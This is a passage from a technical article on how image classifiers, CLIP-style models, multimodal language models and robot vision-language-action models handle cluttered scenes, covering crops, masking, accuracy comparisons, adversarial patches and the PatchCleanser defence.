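Masking could even raise confidence in a wrong label. Inception called an acoustic guitar electric, for example, and a mask that kept the fretboard but covered the body might well have raised its confidence in "electric guitar".

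Carter and colleagues took this kind of search much further in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). Their software removes pieces of a picture and classifies what is left, until it reaches the smallest set of pixels that still gives high confidence, as Bild explains in *Machine Learning Confidence Crisis*. That confidence is 99% in the examples he reproduces.

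Networks trained on CIFAR-10 stayed confident when 95% of a picture was masked. That left about 51 of its 1,024 pixels visible, and people could not make out any meaningful feature in them. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found that pixels near the border were enough to both train and test a classifier.

The team left the remaining pixels unchanged, so the pictures were not doctored to fool a network. The patterns really do predict the labels in the benchmark, so a network that uses them can score well on its test pictures, and its confidence there may even be well calibrated. That confidence would be unjustified for photographs from another source, where the patterns may not hold. Averaging several networks reduced the problem, as did randomly deleting parts of the input during training.

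The search picks out the most extreme cases, and an ordinary crop around a guitar is much less likely to mislead. But the result shows that a classifier can be confident even when the crop contains nothing a person would recognise. A rise in confidence after masking part of a picture is weak evidence on its own that the new answer is better. Irrelevant pixels can also change the answer, as they did for the cat that a detector labelled a zebra. Masking does not reliably raise confidence either. In the 2022 experiment, confidence hardly changed with masks meant to keep only the dog.

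### Choosing a crop without the label

In everyday use, a classifier has to produce one answer from several crops without access to the correct label. It can take the answer from the crop with the highest confidence or average the probabilities from all the crops. Taesiri and colleagues tried both methods with enlarged crops. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, along with the older method of averaging over ten standard crops, which are five overlapping squares and their mirror images.

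| Rule | ImageNet, original labels | ImageNet, ReaL labels | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual single crop | 75.75% | 82.63% | 0.21% |
| Most confident enlarged crop | 73.24% | 80.36% | 16.11% |
| Average of enlarged crops | 77.30% | 84.68% | 6.23% |
| Average of ten standard crops | 77.43% | 84.31% | 1.00% |

On ImageNet's original labels, averaging predictions over the enlarged crops raised accuracy by 1.55 points, about 7% of the 21 points possible if the best of 324 crops were chosen for each image. The ten standard crops did just as well. Choosing the crop with the most confident prediction made ResNet-50 less accurate than using a single crop.

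The most confident crop may show the wrong object. Suppose a classifier gives "guitar" a probability of 0.54 and "dog" 0.44 on the whole picture. Cropping to the guitar changes these to 0.96 and 0.02, and cropping to the dog changes them to 0.01 and 0.98. The most confident answer is then "dog", which is wrong if the label is "guitar" or if a user wants to know what instrument is in the picture.

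Choosing the most confident crop lowered accuracy by 2.51 points with the original labels and by 2.27 points with the ReaL labels, which often accept either object. The ReaL labels omit many second objects, but the small difference suggests that in most of the additional mistakes the classifier named something that was not in the picture, rather than a second object.

Using many crops makes such mistakes likely. The researchers used 136 enlarged crops for ResNet-50. If each crop independently had a 1% chance of producing a confident mistake, the chance of at least one would be 75%. The real chance would be lower because overlapping crops tend to produce the same mistakes, but the rule still favors whichever crop looks most like something on the list.

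On ImageNet-A, the prediction from the most confident crop was right far more often than the average of the predictions from all the crops. The objects there tend to be surrounded by clutter, and if only a few crops show the object well, the others outweigh them in the average. Which method works better therefore depends on the kind of picture, which is usually unknown in advance.

Averaging also does little to raise confidence when a picture contains two objects. In the example above, the average over the three views is 0.50 for "guitar" and 0.48 for "dog", which is about as uncertain as the prediction for the whole picture.

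In *MEMO* (2021), Zhang, Levine and Finn describe a method that adjusts the network itself for each new picture. It makes $B$ altered copies $x_1, \dots, x_B$ of the picture, averages the network's probabilities over them, and computes the entropy of the average:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_c(x_b), \qquad H = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

It then changes all the network's weights slightly to reduce $H$, which requires no label, and classifies the original picture with the adjusted network. The entropy reaches zero only when the network assigns all the probability to the same class for every copy, so reducing it favors predictions that are confident and agree across copies.

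The original version distorts the copies in many ways, such as rotating them or changing their colours. Taesiri and colleagues replaced these distortions with random crops and used 16 copies per picture. On ImageNet, the original version raised the accuracy of one ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 77.27%, and the crop version raised it to 77.50%. On ObjectNet, accuracy rose from 35.92% to 38.38% with the original version and to 38.85% with the crop version. Across three variants of ResNet-50 and five test sets, the average gain was 2.51 percentage points for the original version and 2.79 for the crop version.

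The crops also cut the time per ImageNet picture from 1.24 to 0.64 seconds. But the gain on ImageNet was no larger than the 1.55 points that simple averaging had achieved with a slightly different ResNet-50.

Lower entropy is a poor guide when a picture has two objects. If the average probabilities across the copies are 0.50 for "guitar" and 0.48 for "dog", the network can reduce the entropy by answering "guitar" for every copy or "dog" for every copy. The formula does not include which object the user cares about, so a chance lead of two points may determine which label the network chooses. The adjusted network would then be more confident without any new evidence from the picture.

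Taesiri and colleagues show maps of the image regions that influenced ResNet-50 before and after the adjustment. In a photograph of a pug, the network responded to a kitchen appliance before the adjustment and to the dog afterward, which made its answer correct. The same shift would have counted as a mistake if the photograph had been labeled as the appliance.

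## Whether models trained on text and images still have the problem

ImageNet classifiers learn from one label per photograph. Many newer models learn from pictures paired with text about them, and a caption can mention both the guitar and the dog. The two main kinds are networks such as CLIP, which compare a picture with short written descriptions, and multimodal language models such as GPT-5.4, which take a picture as input and write an answer.

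### Scoring a picture against written prompts

CLIP consists of two networks called encoders. The image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder converts a sentence into a list of the same length. To classify a photograph, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a guitar". CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the picture's list $u$ and each prompt's list $v_c$:

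$$s_c = \frac{u\cdot v_c}{\|u\|\,\|v_c\|}$$

CLIP multiplies the similarity between the image and each text prompt by a constant, about 100 in OpenAI's released models, and applies softmax to the results. The scaled similarities are therefore the logits, and a higher probability for one prompt leaves less for the others, as with the classes in an ImageNet classifier.

Suppose the picture of the guitar and the dog has a similarity of 0.27 to the guitar prompt, 0.26 to the dog prompt and 0.20 to each of 998 others. CLIP gives the guitar a probability of 0.44 and the dog 0.16. If the user had written only the guitar and dog prompts, the guitar would get 0.73, and with only a guitar prompt and a teapot prompt, it would get 0.999. The similarities are the same each time, so CLIP's confidence depends heavily on which alternatives the user includes.

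CLIP's training creates the same competition. For each picture in a batch of captioned pictures, softmax assigns a probability to every caption in the batch. The penalty is lowest when the picture's own caption gets all the probability. A second penalty does the same for each caption across the pictures.

SigLIP, a later network of this type, replaces softmax in training with a separate yes-or-no probability for each combination of picture and text:

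$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s_c+b)}}$$

Training sets the constants $a$ and $b$. A batch of 1,000 captioned pictures has 1,000 matching picture-caption pairs and 999,000 mismatched ones, and SigLIP learns from each pair separately. The guitar and dog prompts can now both get a high probability.

Incomplete labels are still a problem. If a photograph contains a dog but is captioned "my new guitar", and another picture in the batch is captioned "a dog", training lowers the photograph's score for "a dog". SigLIP's output is therefore closer to the chance that a text is the picture's own caption than to the chance that an object is present. Using the sigmoid instead of softmax also can't change which prompt comes first for a given set of similarities, because both rank prompts in the same order.

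Both networks represent the whole picture as a single vector, which may weaken the evidence for each object. If that vector were the sum of one vector per object, all equally long and at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity to each of $n$ objects would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.5 for four. This loss resembles dilution, and using a sigmoid does not prevent it.

CLIP, which is trained on text and images, seems to have roughly the same problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that a picture's similarity to the label of any one object falls as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, the picture was about as similar to the label as random noise was. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple linear classifiers used CLIP's image features to identify the attributes of individual objects. They were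 right about 90% of the time in scenes with two objects and about 60% in scenes with many, which is still well above chance. The features therefore retain some information about individual objects even in crowded scenes.

### Answers in words

A multimodal language model usually contains an image encoder of the same kind. LLaVA-OneVision uses SigLIP, for example, and Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2. The encoder typically passes features for many patches of the picture to a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax divides the probability among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary.

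A model that generates its answer as text has no single logit for the class "guitar", and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "acoustic" has a probability of 0.5 and "guitar" has a probability of 0.98 after it, the answer "acoustic guitar" has a probability of 0.49. The rest may belong to "guitar", "a guitar" or "a dog playing a guitar", which are also true. A low probability can therefore mean that the model could have phrased the answer in several ways, even if nothing about the picture is uncertain.

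A user can also ask the model how sure it is. If it writes "90%", that number is generated text and need not equal the probability of the answer. A 90% written by GPT-5.4 is therefore a different quantity from a 90% softmax score from ResNet-50, and its calibration is a separate question.

Restricting the model's output to the names on a list can give something closer to class probabilities. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that does this, but with 1,000 classes it takes 1,000 times as long as generating an answer directly.

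Users can also avoid the original problem through how they word a question. They can ask "What instrument is in this picture?" to specify which object matters, or "What is in this picture?" to let the model mention both. The tests below mostly rule this out because they require one class name per picture.

### Accuracy on pictures with one or several valid classes

Volkov and colleagues compared the different types of model on their relabelled validation set. The table gives permissive accuracy for seven of the ten models, on the 31,448 pictures with one valid class and on the 16,666 with more than one.

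| Model | Type | One valid class | Several valid classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Image classifier | 91.52% | 91.11% | −0.41 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Image classifier | 90.76% | 90.08% | −0.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pretrained on images | 88.97% | 85.28% | −3.69 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Compares pictures with prompts | 89.69% | 87.66% | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 77.86% | 77.22% | −0.64 |
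| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 74.48% | 75.60% | +1.12 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 75.97% | 79.08% | +3.11 |

The differences between the two groups of pictures are small for every model, and two of the multimodal models do better on the crowded group. Because the scoring is permissive, these results don't show that clutter no longer matters.

Suppose a picture has two valid classes and GPT-5.4 has the same chance $r$ of recognising each object. If it picks one object and then tries to name it, its permissive accuracy is $r$, and a score of 77.22% would mean that the second object barely reduced recognition. But if it names whichever object it recognises, and recognising one is independent of recognising the other, its accuracy is $1-(1-r)^2$. A model that recognised 77.86% of objects would then score 95% on such pictures, so a score of 77.22% would mean that $r$ had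 fallen to about 52%.

The real value could be anywhere in that range. The comparison shows only that these models give a valid label about as often for crowded pictures as for simple ones. It doesn't measure how often they recognise a particular object or how confident they are.

The two groups also contain different subjects, which could explain Qwen3-VL's better score on crowded pictures. ImageNet has many photographs of animals alone, and their exact names can be hard to identify. On 159 pictures from four weasel-family classes that an expert had relabelled, Kisel and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL classified 50.94% correctly and EVA-02 80.50%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 84.28%, so not every multimodal model has trouble identifying these animals.

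EVA-02's lead over the multimodal models partly reflects how well it has learned ImageNet's labels. On single-label pictures where the annotators rejected the original label, GPT-5.4 was right 46.11% of the time and EVA-02 35.58%. On multi-label pictures with a rejected label, GPT-5.4 was right 40.16% of the time and EVA-02 29.78%.

The relabelling may favor multimodal models a little. In the study by Kisel and colleagues, annotators rechecked disputed pictures with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous suggestions. This relabelling raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the disputed single-label pictures from 34.37% to 55.20%. Many of its answers were probably right all along, but the annotators may also have accepted some they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

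### How the way of asking affects the score

Kisel and colleagues tested five multimodal models on 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, which excluded most wild animals. In different tests, the models chose from four options, chose from the full list of 1,000 class names, or answered freely. A text encoder then matched each free answer to the closest class name.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the options it was given. On a sample of 625 pictures, scored against ImageNet's original labels, it was right 99.62% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes. Its accuracy fell to 90.66% when the researchers chose wrong options that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the label, and to 74.69% when it was given the full list of classes.

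Using random wrong options in a multiple-choice test removes most of the difficulty of a crowded picture. The researchers made sure that none of these options was a valid label, so "guitar" and "dog" would never both have been options for a picture containing both. In another version, the right option was a label from the new annotations, and the wrong ones were classes that EVA-02 often confuses with it. GPT-4o then scored 92.45% on single-label pictures and 70.09% on multi-label ones. The 22-point gap suggests that permissive scoring hides difficulty in recognising particular objects, although some of the right options may have been minor objects that a person would also overlook. The sample had only 240 multi-label pictures.

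Whether Qwen3-VL does better on multi-label pictures also depends on how the question is asked. When it could answer freely, it scored 73.61% on single-label pictures and 78.71% on multi-label ones. When it had to give an exact name from the full list, it scored 70.15% and 70.04% on the same pictures. The full-list prompt asked for the main object, which may have discouraged answers that named a valid but less prominent one.

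The figures in one of the study's tables show that ten of the thirteen models, including all five multimodal ones, were more accurate on multi-label pictures than on single-label ones. The table's caption, however, states that all the models were more accurate on single-label pictures. As with the ReImageNet scores, the higher accuracy on multi-label pictures may be due in large part to their having more right answers.

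The format of the reply also affects accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision was right 42.56% of the time when it replied with class names but only 7.68% of the time when it replied with class numbers, such as 0 for "tench". For GPT-4o the difference was four percentage points. A low score can therefore reflect trouble with the instructions, and comparisons with ordinary classifiers need to allow for this.

Multimodal models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list they were given. GPT-4o did this on 4.0% of single-label pictures and 6.0% of multi-label ones, and LLaVA-OneVision did it on 24.1% and 29.0%. Many of these answers, which the researchers call hallucinations, are reasonable descriptions. For example, GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a picture that the annotators labelled "albatross" and "mountain". When the researchers replaced Qwen3-VL's unlisted answers with the closest names on the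 list, about 39% were right.

When a picture contains no ImageNet object, a name outside the ImageNet class list can be the best answer. A softmax classifier must still pick a class from the list, but GPT-4o gave an unlisted name 16.4% of the time on such pictures, about four times as often as on single-label pictures. The usual scoring would count these answers as mistakes, although they may describe the pictures correctly.

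### A preference for large objects

Accuracy scores don't show which object a model identifies when several are present. To test this, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, generated scenes with two to five everyday objects, which let them control each object's size. They compared CLIP's features for each scene with its features for pictures of single objects, and recorded which object's picture was the closest match.

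In scenes with one large object and three small ones, the large object was the closest match 65.22% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 77.66% for SigLIP. If size made no difference, each object would be the closest match 25% of the time.

These percentages may come from very few scenes. The four figures for OpenAI's CLIP (65.22%, 17.39%, 8.70% and 8.70%) are exactly what 15, 4, 2 and 2 scenes out of 23 would give, and SigLIP's figures fit a total of 188. The full collection has about 190,000 scenes, so perhaps the researchers counted only scenes whose closest match was one of the four objects. If so, CLIP usually matched the scene to an object that wasn't there, which would be a more serious failure than a preference for large objects.

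The results on ordinary COCO photographs are more informative, particularly when Abbasi and colleagues compared each photograph with object names, because CLIP classifies pictures this way. The largest object's name was the closest match 51.49% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 47.09% for SigLIP. Each of the other three objects was the closest match between 10% and 27% of the time. SigLIP's yes-or-no training therefore did little to reduce the preference for the largest object.

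The researchers attribute it to the number of patches an object covers. They measured the attention from the network's summary to each patch and found that larger objects received more in total. Attention pooling would produce this effect if its weights were spread fairly evenly over the picture.

Factors other than an object's size also affect how easily CLIP recognises it. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) lists the ten classes that CLIP recognises most and least easily. The easy ones are conspicuous or have little connection with other classes, while the hard ones are inconspicuous or tend to appear with many other things, so CLIP responds to the more noticeable object. Position may matter too, since *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes a bias toward the centre of the picture.

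Preferring the largest object is often sensible for a classifier that has to give one name, but it becomes a fault when the user wants to identify a small object or list everything in the picture. This preference can also make CLIP confident about a crowded picture because one object dominates the features, while an equally recognisable object gets a low score.

### A preference for objects mentioned first

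CLIP's text encoder has a similar preference, for objects mentioned first. When Abbasi and colleagues gave it captions that listed four objects, the closest single-object caption named the first object 50.31% of the time, the second 20.74% and the fourth only 6.79%. Two text encoders trained without pictures favored the last object. The researchers suggest that captions tend to mention large objects first, so the image encoder's preference for large objects leads the text encoder to favor the first object during training.

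*Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025) shows how the two preferences combine. Each model chose between a correct caption that named every object in a scene and one that replaced an object with something absent. When both captions named the largest object first, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 80.48% of the time. Moving that object to the end of the correct caption reduced its accuracy to 60.71%. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 84.73% to 74.09%, and that of a CLIP version trained on the public LAION collection fell from 82.82% to 50.62%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

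Word order matters less in ordinary classification, where each prompt names one class, than it does for a prompt such as "a photo of a dog with a guitar", which someone might write to cover both objects. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that the newer SigLIP 2 also favors the beginning of a text. Putting copies of the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." before a caption made the networks tested worse at finding the matching picture.

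### Naming several objects at once

Multimodal language models can list everything in a picture, but they sometimes list things that aren't there. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested models by marking objects in each picture and asking the models to identify them. The models made more such mistakes when asked about several objects at once than when asked about one.

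The marks showed the model which objects to name, which rules out two of the four explanations for errors in crowded pictures: an arbitrary choice of label and reasonable doubt about which object the user meant. The mistakes could come from interference between the objects' features or from the way the model writes its list. The mix of classes among the marked objects also affected the mistakes, so the researchers suggested that models use shortcuts, such as relying on which classes tend to appear together.

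Kisel and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind across separate pictures. They sent models ten pictures per request, and when all ten came from the same ImageNet class, the models often gave them all the same label. Compared with mixed requests, grouping by class raised accuracy on the original labels from 63.47% to 76.96% for Qwen3-VL and from 75.78% to 86.03% for GPT-4o. The shortcut helped here because the pictures did share a class, but in a single picture of three dogs and a fox, it could lead a model to label the fox a dog.

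### A small distractor in the corner

Pasting something irrelevant into a picture is a more direct test. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed an unrelated 40-by-40-pixel icon in a random corner of pictures from HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to reveal visual illusions and hallucinations. The icon never covered anything relevant to the question. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model from 2025, after three kinds of further training.

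| Training method | Original pictures | With the icon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.8% | 58.9% | −3.9 |
| VPPO | 64.2% | 60.0% | −4.2 |
| RECAP | 66.6% | 63.2% | −3.4 |

Dilution is an unlikely cause because adding the icon didn't shrink the rest of the picture. The model was also answering a specific question, so the icon was not a valid answer that the scoring missed. Yet the icon in the corner still changed a few answers in every hundred, much as Rosenfeld's elephant affected the detection of objects it didn't touch.

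The researchers write that RECAP's lead over GRPO narrows when they grey out 30% of each picture's patches, but they report a lead of 6.9 points on those pictures and 3.8 on the originals. Because of this inconsistency, the loss of about four points needs confirmation from another study. Larger models may also lose less.

### Looking again and cropping

RECAP trains a model to attend to the picture again while it reasons. A multimodal model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers, and Kang and colleagues found that its attention to the picture rises again at certain points in successful answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 4.9 points when they blocked attention to the picture at those points, but by only 1.3 points when they blocked it at other, randomly chosen points. Increasing attention to the picture at suitable points in failed answers recovered 3.0 points.

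Training with RECAP raised accuracy on the original pictures by 3.8 points over GRPO and needed no extra computation when answering. The gain came mainly from long answers. For answers of 30 tokens or fewer, as in simple object identification, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other. Looking at the picture again may therefore help with questions that take several steps.

A crop gives a model both a second look and a closer view. Volkov and colleagues tested this with Gemma 4, using the boxes their annotators drew. The table compares Gemma 4 with EVA-02.

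| Input | Gemma 4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 75.41% | 91.43% |
| Crop of the largest object | 69.76% | 80.64% |
| Right on at least one crop | 81.69% | 92.16% |
| All crops counted separately | 59.68% | 57.95% |

Gemma 4 was 16 points behind EVA-02 on whole pictures but slightly ahead on the full set of crops, many of which show small objects. The researchers think this is because multimodal models learn from more varied pictures, while supervised classifiers learn mainly from whole photographs.

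Cropping to the largest object lowered Gemma 4's measured accuracy, but the researchers scored the whole pictures more leniently than the crops, as they had with EVA-02. If Gemma 4's correct answers on multi-label pictures named the largest object about 65% of the time, as EVA-02's did, it would have named the largest object in about 66% of the whole pictures. Cropping would then have helped by about four percentage points, whereas it made almost no difference to EVA-02.

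Gemma 4 also answered correctly on at least one crop 6.3 points more often than on the whole picture, though part of that gain comes from the extra attempts. The annotators chose every crop, whereas a model that crops for itself must first find the relevant part of the picture, and it could miss a small object for the same reasons it does when answering directly.

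## What clutter means for robots, attacks and safety checks

A wrong or low-confidence label does no harm until something acts on it. If a photo album files a picture of a guitar under "dog", the album's owner loses a few seconds. The stakes are higher when a machine moves, brakes or blocks a picture based on a network's output before anyone checks it, and higher still when someone has arranged the scene to cause the mistake.

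### Robots in cluttered scenes

Some of the clearest measurements of practical failure come from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and output the arm's movements. They don't choose from a list of classes, so their failures are only indirect evidence about classifiers. But they do have to find one object among several, and their mistakes affect what the arm physically does.

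In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models in 6,000 simulated scenes. They used six simple tasks, such as lifting a Coke can or stacking cubes, and scattered 1 to 12 household objects around the target. They left out objects that would have made the instruction ambiguous, kept some space around the target, and discarded scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden. The table shows success rates for the three models they tested on every task.

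| Model | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes | Cluttered scenes, without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% |

SpatialVLA's success rate fell the most, by about 34 percentage points, and it failed in more than half of the cases it would otherwise have handled. In some failures, the robot mistook one object for another. One robot grasped a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another took a blue, box-shaped can of Spam instead of a green can of 7UP. But the three models' arms also touched a distractor in 68% to 87% of scenes. A distractor can make a robot fail just by being in the way, so the drop in success probably overstates how much recognition got worse.

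At least one of the three models succeeded in about 67% of the scenes, and CogACT shared only about 45% of its successes with π0. Much of the failure therefore came from the individual models rather than from a lack of information in the picture.

The paper's comparison of partly hidden and fully visible targets is less reliable. It lists π0's success as 34.6% without occlusion and 12.4% with it, but these figures add up to the overall success rate of 47.0%, so they must be shares of all scenes. They can't be compared without knowing how many scenes had a partly hidden target. A separate breakdown shows success falling steeply as more of the target is hidden, then levelling off at about 20% occlusion.

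Rasouli and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm in 216 scenes with up to 16 distractors. After training on 42 demonstrations of each skill, all without distractors, it succeeded 47% of the time. Adding 45 demonstrations per skill with distractors raised success to 65%, and success without a collision rose from 33% to 48%. Collisions fell from 38% to 27%, but failed grasps fell only from 29% to 23%.

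Even the 18-point gain may not be entirely due to the distractors, because the second version of π0 was trained on about twice as many demonstrations. A fairer comparison would have added 45 demonstrations without distractors to the first version's training data.

### Removing distractors from the robot's view

If distractors cause the failures, software could erase them from the image before the robot's model receives it. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulation. For the instruction "put spoon on towel", the method keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot. A segmentation network, which outlines objects named in words, finds these and any objects on a list of likely distractors, such as forks and spatulas. A second network then replaces the distractors with plausible background.

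The segmentation network may outline a spatula when prompted with "spoon", so the method also compares the network's confidence in the two names. If the network scores the spatula 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, the difference is −0.3, which makes the method less likely to choose the spatula as its target.

The researchers added 0 to 18 distractors and ran 200 trials for each condition. With 18 distractors that resembled the spoon, π0's success rate rose from 43.0% to 77.5% when the method removed them. The spoon stayed the same size in the picture, so dilution can't explain the improvement. Song and colleagues attribute the failures to "feature dilution", but they describe distractors corrupting the features that the robot needs, which is closer to interference. Competition could also explain the improvement, since the robot sometimes reached for the wrong object.

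On a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, the method consistently did worse than leaving the picture alone. Without the method, the models did slightly better when the scene had a moderate number of extra objects. The researchers suggest that these objects made the scene more like the training data and served as visual anchors, so erasing them removed useful context. They also suspect that the generated background sometimes distorted the scene, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

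The way the software fills the gaps strongly affects success. When the researchers filled them with a flat average colour, the success rate on the spoon task was only 56.5%, another case of a mask disturbing the network that receives it. The rate was 65.0% when they skipped the checks on the target's identity.

The method takes about 4.9 seconds to prepare the first picture and then adds about a tenth of a second per step. It reuses the cleaned background from the first picture, so it can go wrong if someone moves a distractor. Erasing objects that are still on the table is also a safety problem, because the robot may hit them, and a success rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

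A robot's model can also learn to focus on the relevant part of an image. In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid or blurred regions of the camera images, measured how much worse the model then predicted the correct movement, and trained it to attend to the regions whose loss hurt its predictions most. Average success on four real tasks, including plugging in a connector, rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. The tasks required precision of a millimetre or less, so the gain is better evidence about fine control than about clutter.

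### Robots that distractors hardly affect

Other studies have found much smaller effects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in a different simulator. Adding confounding objects lowered success only slightly for five of them, including π0. Moving the target lowered it a lot, which suggests that the models had learned where the target usually was rather than what it looked like.

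Further tests support that explanation. When the researchers deleted the instruction, one model did about as well as before on a set of object-handling tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to repeat the original action. A robot that reaches for a memorised place is hard to distract, but it would also pick up any other object left in that place.

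Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, found something similar when they compared a model that used ordinary images with models that used scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. Adding 3 to 9 distractors reduced the image-based model's average success rate by 3.3%, presumably percentage points, from a base of only 14.8%. The success rate of their preferred scene-graph model barely fell. But when its task was to close a door, that model ignored the door and used little except information about the robot's own arm and gripper, so it seems to have learned a fixed movement.

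The size of the clutter effect depends on the test. It should be largest when the robot has to identify the target and the distractors resemble it. A small effect is reassuring only if the robot also succeeds when the target moves.

### Printed patches and misleading text

An attacker can cause similar failures on purpose. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues introduced adversarial patches, printed stickers whose pattern makes a classifier give the wrong name. One sticker, placed beside a banana, made a classifier answer "toaster". They argued that single-label training contributes to the weakness because a network that must give one name per picture learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and a patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

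Average pooling offers limited protection against a patch. If a patch covers 2% of the grid and affects nothing else, it must produce evidence of 500 at each position to add 10 to a class's logit. That is far more than the 12 per position in the earlier guitar example, but an ordinary network has no upper limit on the evidence at one position. In most networks, the patch can also interfere with features elsewhere in the picture.

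Accidental clutter differs from an attack in two ways. A dog beside a guitar is a real object, so permissive scoring would accept "dog", but "toaster" is wrong even under permissive scoring when there is no toaster. Averaging over many ordinary photographs can also give an estimate of the chance of an accident, but high average accuracy offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for the worst case.

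Written words can mislead some networks without any special pattern. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP labelled an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, where visible words often match the caption, so it treats writing as evidence, much as it might treat snow as evidence for a snow leopard. A slogan on a T-shirt could cause the same mistake by accident. We can't tell from this result how often writing misleads the multimodal language models of 2026, which read much better than CLIP. Better reading might help them recognise that the words are only a note, or it might give the words more influence.

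Adversarial patches still cause errors in recently trained networks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. A patch covering 2.4% of the pixels lowered its accuracy on the test pictures from 99.2% to 76.6%. Altering one speed-limit sign changed a smaller network's classification from 100 to 120.

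The researchers added these patches digitally. They also cite a 2018 demonstration by Eykholt and colleagues in which physical stickers made a network misread stop signs. Both are experiments, and ResNet-50 is an old design, so neither shows how often current driving systems fail.

### Two rounds of masks

Covering an attacker's patch should restore the right answer, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore tries masks all over the picture. It works with any image classifier and usually uses 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid. The masks overlap enough that at least one completely covers a patch of the expected size, wherever it is. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each mask has to be 64 pixels wide.

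The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, give that answer.
2. If they disagree, find the most common answer and set aside every mask that led to a different one.
3. Leave one of those masks in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all the answers still agree with the first mask's answer, give that answer. Otherwise, discard it and try the next.
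4. If none of these answers survives, give the most common answer from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier call a guitar a toaster. In the first round, 34 masks miss the patch, and the classifier still answers "toaster". It answers "guitar" when one mask covers the patch, and "banjo" when another hides part of the guitar. With the "guitar" mask in place, the classifier answers "guitar" under every second mask because the patch stays covered, so the defence returns that answer. With the "banjo" mask in place, one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "guitar", so the defence discards "banjo".

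### What the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues prove that the defence can't fail on a picture if the classifier names the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this means checking 666 combinations, including single masks.

The proof rules out each way the defence could give a wrong answer. The first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong answer, because one mask covers the patch and the classifier then answers correctly. A wrong answer from the first round can't survive the second, because the mask that produced it didn't cover the patch. Some second mask does, and the classifier then gives the right answer, which breaks the agreement. The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority, because the first-round mask that covers the patch would already have led to the right answer in the second round.

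The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works, but it covers only patches up to the size the defender planned for. Checking it requires the true label, so researchers can do this on a labelled test set but not on a new photograph. The share of test pictures that pass is an estimate of how well the defence will work in use.

The defence lowered a transformer's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures only slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9%. The guarantee held for 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The proof doesn't cover the remaining pictures, though they may still be safe. In a smaller test with 500 pictures, the guarantee held for 63.2% against one patch of 2% and 45.8% against two patches of 1% each.

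The defence's main drawback is computing time. It took 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but the guarantee held for only 44.3% of pictures.

This defence can go wrong on a crowded picture even without an attacker. Suppose a picture contains a small guitar and a large dog, and the classifier answers "guitar" unless a mask hides the guitar. With the guitar hidden, the classifier may answer "dog" wherever a second mask is added, because enough of the dog stays visible. The defence would then treat the real guitar as a patch and return "dog". The small loss of accuracy on ImageNet suggests this seldom matters there, but many ImageNet pictures have one large subject.

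### When a mask hides the evidence

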